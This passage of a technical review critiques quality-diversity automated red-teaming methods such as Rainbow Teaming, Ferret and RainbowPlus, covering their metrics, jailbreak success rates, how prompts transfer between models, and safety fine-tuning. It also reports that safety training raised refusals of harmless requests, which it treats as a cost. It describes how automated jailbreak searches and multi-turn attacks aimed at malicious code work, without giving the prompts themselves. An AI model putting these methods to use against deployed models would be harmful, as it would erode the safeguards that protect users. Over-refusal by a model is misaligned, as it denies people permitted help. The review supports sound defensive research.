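The Simpson values work out to 0.877 and 0.896, where the paper gives 0.87 and 0.90, so the gap is 2 points, not the reported 3. Toh and colleagues describe 1 as the most diverse score, but with 11 categories the index can't exceed 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. Ruby Teaming is almost at this maximum even though it has no successes in one category and only four in another.

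The indices also don't measure how often a method succeeds. Suppose a method succeeds in 10% of the cells in every category, which gives it one successful prompt in each. Every nᵢ/N is then 1/11, the numerator of the Shannon formula is ln 11, and the evenness is 1, the maximum. This method would score higher than Ruby Teaming, although it has 11 successes and Ruby Teaming has 81. All 11 prompts could use the same attack style, because the index measures only how successes are spread across risk categories.

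Finding more attacks can lower the evenness score. If the same method found nine more attacks in one category and none elsewhere, its evenness would fall from 1 to 0.77, even though the developer would have learned more about the target.

The category counts are more useful than either index, but ten cells per category is a small sample. Ferret reports a later run of Rainbow Teaming with the same mutator, target and evaluator. The total was similar, at 54 successes instead of 59, but successes fell from four to zero in violent crimes and from eight to four in intellectual property, and rose from zero to five in specialized advice. If the baseline can change this much between studies, Ruby Teaming's seven successes in specialized advice are weak evidence that its memory helps there in particular.

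Dang and colleagues report success rates by risk category for one target, Ministral 8B, and one set of starting prompts. The rates range from 81% for sexual content to 93% for categories such as criminal planning. They cover only prompts that had already passed the entrance test, so a category in which very few candidates passed could still have a 93% success rate.

### Variety of wording

Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in a set overlap. It compares each prompt with the others using BLEU, the word-overlap metric in Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter, and averages the results:

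Self-BLEU = (1/n) × Σ BLEU(xᵢ, the other n − 1 prompts).

Samvelyan and colleagues used it and three other measures to test the similarity filter's effect. BERTScore compares the meaning of texts using a language model's internal representations. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The compression ratio is the size of the archive's text divided by its compressed size, so repetition raises it.

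| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Both archives fill all 100 cells of the grid, so their coverage is the same. The unfiltered archive has the higher success rate, and it would also have the higher QD-Score with a judge that gives clear verdicts. However, it is much more repetitive by all four text measures, because one attack can fill many cells.

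Samvelyan and colleagues point out that this has some use, because an attack that works regardless of category exposes a general weakness in the target. But in that case, 99 successful cells are a poor estimate of the number of weaknesses, which could be far smaller. None of the five measures in the table gives that number.

Dang and colleagues report 1 − Self-BLEU, and both RainbowPlus and their Rainbow Teaming baseline score about 0.84. The original Rainbow Teaming archive had a Self-BLEU of 0.42, so it would score 0.58 by the same measure. The higher scores are not evidence that the later archives were more varied, because Self-BLEU depends heavily on how it is calculated.

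Average word overlap depends on whether each prompt is compared with the others pooled together or one at a time. Three harmless questions show the difference: "Where is the old bridge?", "Where is the new library?" and "Who built the old library?" The example counts only single words, as Dang and colleagues do. With pooling, four of the five words in each "where" question appear in at least one of the other two questions, as do three of the five in the "who" question, so the average is 0.73. When each question is compared with the others one at a time, the average is 0.47.

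The gap between the pooled and pairwise calculations grows with the size of the set. In a set of 100 prompts, almost every common word in one prompt also occurs somewhere in the other 99, so the pooled single-word score would be close to 1. Dang and colleagues describe their measure as pairwise, which fits their low Self-BLEU of about 0.16. This also explains why they measured only one prompt per cell, since 100 prompts form 4,950 pairs, while the 10,418 prompts in RainbowPlus's largest archive form about 54 million.

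An average over several runs can also hide a bad one. On Gemma 2 9B, RainbowPlus's diversity score was 0.79 with a spread of 0.14 across the six sets of starting prompts, compared with 0.01 on every other target. These numbers would fit five runs near 0.85 and one near 0.5. One of the six runs had a success rate of 40%, while the other five had at least 83%, and it may be the run with low diversity.

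Even a correctly calculated score gives little information about the attacks themselves. A hundred translations of one request into different languages would share almost no words and score close to 1, as would random strings of letters.

### What each paper leaves out

| Method | Filled cells | QD-Score | Success by risk category | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, safety | full by design | no | only in pictures of example archives | Self-BLEU and three other measures |
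| Rainbow Teaming, trivia | yes | no, but mean fitness | not applicable | Self-BLEU |
| Ruby Teaming | no | no | yes, with two indices | no |
| Ferret | no | no | yes | no |
| RainbowPlus | no, only the number of prompts | no | for one target and one set of seeds | for one prompt per cell |
| QDRT | yes | yes | only in pictures of archives | no |

QDRT checks each prompt's risk and style with classifiers but doesn't measure wording, so its near-complete coverage could include the same phrasing in many cells. Rainbow Teaming does measure wording, but it doesn't check whether prompts match their labels. Attack style is one of the two axes of every safety grid, yet none of the papers includes a table of success rates by style in its main results.

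Too few papers report repeated runs. When Wang and colleagues tested Ruby Teaming on Qwen2.5 7B, its coverage averaged 54% with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Rainbow Teaming averaged 46%, so Ruby Teaming's lead could easily be chance. A single run of each method might have shown either one far ahead.

### One baseline, many success rates

Each successor reports its gain over Rainbow Teaming, so the gain depends on how well that team's version of Rainbow Teaming worked:

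| Tested in the paper on | Mutator | Target | Starting prompts | Evaluator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2-chat 7B | written by a model | GPT-4 | 92% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2-chat 7B | written by a model | Llama Guard | 95% |
| Ruby Teaming | Mistral 7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | Anthropic's attack data | Llama Guard 2 | 54% |
| Ferret | Mistral 7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | Anthropic's attack data | Llama Guard 2 | 49% |
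| Ferret | Mistral 7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | Anthropic's attack data | GPT-4 | 92% |
| RainbowPlus | Qwen2.5 3B | Ministral 8B | Do-Not-Answer | Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.36% |
| RainbowPlus | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B | DangerousQA | Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.84% |

Toh and colleagues say they could not reproduce the original results exactly because their mutator was smaller, but Ferret's figures only partly support this. With GPT-4 as evaluator, the small mutator does as well as the large one. It does worse only when attacks must also match the requested category of harm, which fits the evidence from Ferret's category filter that the small mutator often strays from the requested topic.

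The mutator's instructions may matter as well as its size. The original's instructions for the risk category contain worked examples, but Toh and colleagues' do not. The number of attempts is a less likely cause, because their search generated ten candidates in each of 3,000 iterations, or about 273 per cell, which is not far below the original's 320, and the baseline had stopped improving by iteration 2,000. The evaluator and the grid also changed. The original used Llama Guard with ten risk categories, while Toh and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 with 11.

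The RainbowPlus figures differ from the others in almost every respect, but with four targets and six sets of seeds, they help to separate two of the causes. Across all 24 combinations, Rainbow Teaming's success rate ranges from 2.68% to 63.77%. For a given target, changing the seeds moves it by between 3 and 12 points. Changing the target moves the average from 6% on Gemma 2 9B to 59% on Ministral 8B. (An archive of 100 prompts can't have a success rate of 2.68% in a single count, so the figures are presumably averages over several runs or responses.)

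Gemma's resistance can't fully explain the low figure. RainbowPlus used the same small mutator and reached 83% to 87% on Gemma with five of the six seed sets. Wang and colleagues also found that Rainbow Teaming had a higher QD-Score on Gemma 2 9B (53) than on Llama 3.1 8B (32), the reverse of the order in the RainbowPlus experiments.

The judge is one possible cause. Each target judged its own Rainbow Teaming run, so changing the target also changed the judge. The judge answers yes or no to whether one response is more harmful than another. If Gemma usually answered no, or refused to compare harmful texts, new prompts would rarely replace old ones and the archive would hardly improve. The paper reports no test of this.

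The sampling rule is another possible cause. In the RainbowPlus paper, Dang and colleagues' pseudocode for Rainbow Teaming copies the original formula, which lacks a minus sign, and omits the comment about preferring low-fitness cells. If their code followed this pseudocode, their baseline sampled low-fitness cells less often, which would lower its success rate on every target. Toh and colleagues use the corrected rule.

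The successors' gains therefore shouldn't be ranked against each other. Ruby Teaming reports a gain of 20 percentage points, Ferret 46 and RainbowPlus as much as 86, but the original archives for Llama 2-chat 7B could have improved by only 5 to 8. None of the three successors was tested with a 70B mutator, so it is unclear how much they would improve on Rainbow Teaming as first described. Toh and colleagues expect their method to work at least as well with larger models, but lacked the computing power to test this.

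### Failures that have no cell

Coverage is the share of a grid's cells that contain a successful attack, so even a full archive with correct labels covers only the categories on its axes. If a developer adds one risk category to a full 10-by-10 grid, coverage falls from 100% to 91%, although the target and the stored attacks have not changed. QDRT's grid, for instance, includes a category for abuse of code interpreters (tools a model uses to run programs) that Rainbow Teaming's original grid lacks, so filling the original grid would not reveal that a target lacked protection against this abuse.

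A grid can also miss failures that lie along an axis it doesn't have. The safety grids of Rainbow Teaming and its direct successors hold single prompts, while *RedTWIZ* stores whole conversations. A target that refuses every prompt sent alone may still comply after several turns. The trivia grid only includes questions of up to 96 characters, so its 97% coverage doesn't apply to longer ones.

Adding a category called "other" would not help much. The first odd prompt would fill its cells, and the grid would look complete again.

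Failed attempts do provide some evidence about a listed cell. Suppose that the target refuses all 240 prompts written for it. If the attempts were independent, the success rate of such prompts would, with 95% confidence, be at most

1 − 0.05^(1/240) ≈ 1.2%.

A low upper limit on the attack success rate doesn't prove safety, since an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt will probably succeed within a few hundred tries. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt that the search's mutator writes. If a failure has no cell in the archive, the search may never have tried to elicit it, in which case the upper limit is 100%.

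Dang and colleagues list RainbowPlus's hand-written axes as a limitation and suggest finding new categories automatically. Searches that group prompts by similarity already work without a predefined list of categories, but finding 50 kinds of attack doesn't show how many others exist.

A developer could measure how often a search finds failures that its grid doesn't name by removing one known risk category from the grid, running the search and counting the failures of that kind that it still finds. None of the papers in the table reports such a test. A good result would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show how well the search finds kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

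## What the archives are used for

A developer can use an archive as a map of a model's weaknesses or as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues tested archives as training data on Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023. They also tried each archive on models other than its original target, since an archive that works on many models would avoid the need for a new search for each one.

### Training on the attacks

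The training experiment went as follows:

1. The team ran Rainbow Teaming against the model 15 times, which gave 15 archives of 100 prompts each.
2. They set three archives aside for testing and kept 12, or 1,200 prompts, for training.
3. Llama 2-chat 70B, with a system prompt written for the purpose, wrote a refusal for each training prompt.
4. They fine-tuned the 7B model to answer the training prompts with these refusals.

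| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the 300 held-out prompts, GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of the 300 held-out prompts, Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| Success of PAIR on JailbreakBench, Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
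| Safety score from a reward model | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

A success rate of 0.3% on 300 prompts means about one prompt still worked. But after 2,000 iterations of a new search against the tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

The 39% is the better measure of safety. The held-out prompts are very close to the training data because all 15 archives fill the same 100 cells. Each held-out prompt shares its risk category and attack style with 12 training prompts, written by the same mutator under the same instructions. The held-out prompts are also a fixed list that worked on the old model, while a real attacker who gets a refusal will change the prompt and try again, as the new search does.

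Assuming the earlier estimate of about 240 attempts per cell, and that attempts are independent, success in 92% of cells before training would correspond to a chance of about 1.0% per attempt, and success in 39% after training to about 0.2%. Training would then have made each attempt about five times less likely to succeed, whereas the results on held-out prompts suggest a factor of 300. Real attempts aren't independent, so the fivefold figure is only a rough guide.

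Even the 39% may make the tuned model look more robust than it is, because the second search used the same method that produced the training data. Leaving one attack style out of the training set and then testing the model on it would show whether its robustness extends to styles it wasn't trained on.

PAIR is the only different attack in the experiment, and it rarely succeeded to begin with. The 14% seems to come from dividing PAIR's 14 successes, out of 2,000 prompts, by the benchmark's 100 behaviours.

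After training on 12 prompts per cell, the model resisted nearly all of the three held out from each cell, even though those came from separate runs. Most prompts in a cell may exploit the same weakness, or the model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like an attack. If the first explanation is right, the dozens of prompts that RainbowPlus stores per cell may add little to safety training.

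Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between new searches and further training would make the model more robust, but they report only one round.

### The cost of training on refusals

The maths and exam scores each fell by less than one point, which could easily be noise. The reward models scored the model's answers to Anthropic's collections of harmful and helpful requests. The small drop in helpfulness may come from training only on adversarial prompts, and the team expects that adding ordinary helpful examples would probably remove it.

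The experiment does not measure false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. This is a serious gap, because a model trained only on 1,200 refusals might well refuse too much. An average helpfulness score could miss the problem if few of the requests sound dangerous.

Other safety measures have also increased false refusals. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that filtering both prompts and responses with Llama Guard 3 reduced violations by at least 59% in 12 of 13 risk categories but roughly doubled false refusals.

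Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, got a similar result in an experiment closer to the one with Llama 2. They gave a coding agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests. The agent spent 12 hours writing training examples and fine-tuning the model on them. On held-out questions, another model judged that the fine-tuned model gave harmful help 0.2% of the time, compared with 3.9% for Google's official release. But the fine-tuned model refused harmless requests 7.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the official release.

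### Trying an archive on another model

To test whether prompts transfer between models, Samvelyan and colleagues took three archives for each of four models and tried the prompts on the other three models and GPT-4o. Llama Guard checked four responses to each prompt, and the prompt counted as successful if it judged any of them unsafe. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
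|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, the success rate on a new model was half the rate on the original target. But the average is a poor predictor of any one case, since the rates range from 1% to 93%.

Prompts generally transferred better from a resistant model to a vulnerable one than the other way round. Prompts found against Llama 2 worked 64% of the time on Mistral, but those found against Mistral almost never worked on Llama 2. This is likely because simple prompts are enough to succeed against an easy target. Once a cell holds a prompt that works, the sampling rule directs most further attempts to other cells, even if a better-defended model would refuse that prompt.

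Prompts found by attacking Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, failed 97% of the time on Llama 2-chat but worked as well on Mistral as on Vicuna itself. This suggests that transfer depends more on the models' safety training than on a shared base model.

The table supports the conclusion that attacks found on a free 8B model could work on a leading commercial model of 2024. Samvelyan and colleagues also take the 66% on GPT-4o as a sign that open and closed models don't differ significantly, which is a broader claim than the table supports.

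### Ferret's transfer averages

Ferret reports a similar test of archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B on six models, including GPT-4o. The reported average success rates were 35% for Rainbow Teaming, 47% for Rainbow Teaming with the category filter, and 51% for Ferret with its reward model.

These averages include each archive's success on its own original target, which isn't transfer. Separating the two gives:

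| Method | Published average | Original targets only | Other models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 35% | 54.5% | 31.4% |
| Rainbow Teaming with filter | 47% | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| Ferret | 51% | 94.5% | 42.6% |

Ferret's remaining 4-point lead over the filtered search comes entirely from its Llama 3 archive. Prompts from that archive succeeded 45% of the time on models other than the original target, compared with 32% for the filtered search. Ferret's Llama 2 prompts did slightly worse than the filtered search's, at 41% compared with 45%. With only one archive per method and target, this is weak evidence that the reward model finds more general attacks.

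Between plain Rainbow Teaming and Ferret, success rises by 40 points on the original targets and by only 11 on the others. Much of what a better search gains seems to be specific to the model it attacks. (Better category labels explain part of both gains.)

Developers can use an old archive as a first check on a new model, which takes little compute because it needs no new search. If many of the prompts work, the developer has found a problem. If few do, the new model may be safer, or it may just have different weaknesses.

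### Comparing generations of Gemma

A developer could compare successive versions of a model by running a separate search on each with the same grid. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to Google's Gemma family of open models, using a grid of six attack strategies, six encodings and seven categories of harm, or 252 cells. The study found that safety didn't improve steadily from one generation to the next.

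The grid resembles Mitra's, but its requests come from HarmBench's 400 behaviours instead of a single placeholder. A judge model decides whether the response is a refusal, whether it is harmful and whether it is relevant to the request. These answers determine the fitness:

| Response | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Harmful and relevant | 1 |
| Harmful but off-target | 0.7 |
| Relevant but harmless | 0.3 |
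| Neither harmful nor relevant, but not a refusal | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0 |

This helps guide the search before it finds a fully successful attack. It also means that a harmful response of the wrong kind scores much higher than a harmless response to the right question, so an off-target attack can stay in a cell for some time.

The same judge, Llama 3.1 8B, scores attacks both during the search and when stored attacks are replayed later. This keeps the scoring consistent, but the judge's error rate can still differ between generations. If newer Gemma models write in a style that the judge misclassifies more often, the extra errors would look like a change in safety. Human labels for a sample from each generation would help rule this out.

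### An archive of conversations

*RedTWIZ* used an archive in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which some teams defended AI coding assistants and others tried to get malicious code or hacking advice from them. One of its attacks, MRT-Ferret, adapts Ferret's grid to conversations. Each cell holds five prompts that the attacker sends in sequence. The risk categories are kinds of malicious software and cyberattack, such as ransomware and phishing, and the attack styles come from Rainbow Teaming.

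MRT-Ferret's search differs from Rainbow Teaming's in two ways. First, the mutator rewrites a set of prompts for the category and style the set already has, so attacks never move between cells. Rainbow Teaming did worse under a similar restriction in its own tests. Second, MRT-Ferret improves on Rainbow Teaming by checking a new set's wording against the sets already in the archive, not just against its parent.

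The team tried several combinations of models. For each one, they collected the sets of prompts from iterations 500 to 2,000 and tested them on three assistants from 2024:

| Mutator | Target during search | Scorer during search | Success, Llama 3.1 8B | Success, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Success, Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard | 74% | 12% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | encoder judge | 72% | 26% | 64% |
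| Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | decoder judge | 78% | 33% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama Guard | 84% | 45% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | decoder judge | 89% | 51% | 86% |

(The encoder and decoder judges are two types of classifier that the team trained on conversations from the competition.)

The clearest result comes from comparing the third and fifth rows, which differ only in the mutator. Replacing Mistral 7B with the much larger DeepSeek V3 raised success by 11 to 28 points. This supports the suspicion that small mutators held back many of the Rainbow Teaming baselines in later papers.

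The first row has the lowest success on Claude, which the team attributes to the weaker target used in the search. The transfer results above are consistent with this explanation, but every other row differs from the first in more than the target, so these rows don't isolate the target's effect.

The comparison of scorers is flawed because the team used the decoder judge both to guide the search in the third and fifth rows and to judge malicious code in the tournament. The judge therefore helped determine the final success rates, and some of its advantage over Llama Guard may come from its use at both stages. On a labelled test set, 88% of the conversations it flagged contained malicious code.

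MRT-Ferret fixes its five prompts in advance, while RedTreez, another attack in *RedTWIZ*, bases each message on the target's last reply. With DeepSeek V3 as the attacker in both, RedTreez did better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (66% against 51%), but MRT-Ferret did better on Nova Pro (86% against 74%) and Llama 3.1 8B (89% against 79%).

In the competition, a planner chose an attack for each defender based on how the attacks had performed in a probing round. The whole system succeeded 34.93% of the time in the second tournament, without MRT-Ferret, and 12.29% of the time in the third, after MRT-Ferret was added. The team attributes the fall to stronger defenders, which often refused harmless requests too. These overall rates don't measure the archive's own contribution.

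### Attack systems without a grid

Meta's *FERRET* (Framework for Expansion Reliant Red Teaming), which Mehrabi and colleagues published in March 2026, attacks models through conversations that can mix text and images. It is unrelated to the Ferret discussed so far. An attacker model writes an opening message, a judge marks whether it worked, and a log of these results supplies examples for the next opening. The attacker then continues each conversation for several turns, during which it can invent new strategies.

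The log is closer to Ruby Teaming's memory than to a MAP-Elites archive, since attacks in it don't compete for places. Much of the variety comes from the schedule, which runs 100 conversations for each combination of a safety policy and one of three image strategies, 3,900 in all. Someone still has to list the policies and strategies, as in a grid.

*FERRET* succeeded in 22% of conversations with Llama 4 Maverick, 19% with GPT-4o and 15% with Claude 3 Haiku, 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points more than the better of two earlier methods. These rates cover every conversation, so they aren't comparable with the rates for archives.

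*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of whole attack programs. A language model, GPT-5, reads the programs found so far and writes several new ones. The system tests them on a small set of harmful requests and adds the most successful one to the archive for the next round. The archive grows but has no cells, so it reserves no place for a program that is weaker but different.

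The programs succeeded on 96% to 100% of HarmBench's requests on three small open models. They also worked on commercial models that weren't used in the search, with success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the paper reports 48% in its table and 44% in its text. These figures aren't comparable with Rainbow Teaming's transfer rates, because a program can query a new model and revise its attack, while a stored prompt stays the same.

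Yuan and colleagues also report the kind of narrowing that quality-diversity search is meant to prevent. In one series of ten generations, every new program used attack templates and evolutionary operations such as mutation, and eight used the same technique for suppressing refusals. Their optional fitness measure rewards successful prompts for how much they differ in meaning from earlier ones. It made the attacks more varied but doesn't directly reward new program designs. A grid of program types might reward them, if someone could define useful axes for it.

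Anthropic's Anvil, announced in 2026, takes automation further. Skye and Eam describe it as a system in which Claude searches for jailbreaks in Anthropic's models on its own and designs better safeguards, but they don't say how it stores the attacks it finds. Such an agent could use an archive to track what it has tried, even if it doesn't breed new attacks from the stored ones.

### Which models the methods have been tested on

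Most quality-diversity searches have attacked small open models. In their HarmBench comparison, for example, Dang and colleagues limited the open models to 7 billion parameters. The strongest or newest commercial targets for each method are:

| Method | Commercial targets | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | GPT-4o | replay of stored prompts |
| Ferret | GPT-4o | replay of stored prompts |
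| RainbowPlus | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano | direct attack |
| QDRT | GPT-4.1, GPT-5-Chat | replay of stored prompts |
| PersonaTeaming | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | direct attack |
| MRT-Ferret | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Nova Pro | direct attack on Claude, replay on Nova Pro |
| Mitra's grid | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | direct attack |

The newest models in the table are from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Researchers have tested other automated attacks on more recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, attacked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests.

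Cost may be one obstacle to running a full search on a leading model. Sending tens of thousands of prompts to the target is manageable with a small open model on one's own hardware, but expensive with a large commercial one.

A very resistant target also gives the search less signal to guide it, as Mitra's nearly uniform scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. A pairwise judge might work better, since it could rank one refusal above another for revealing slightly more. Running both kinds of judge against the same resistant model would test this.
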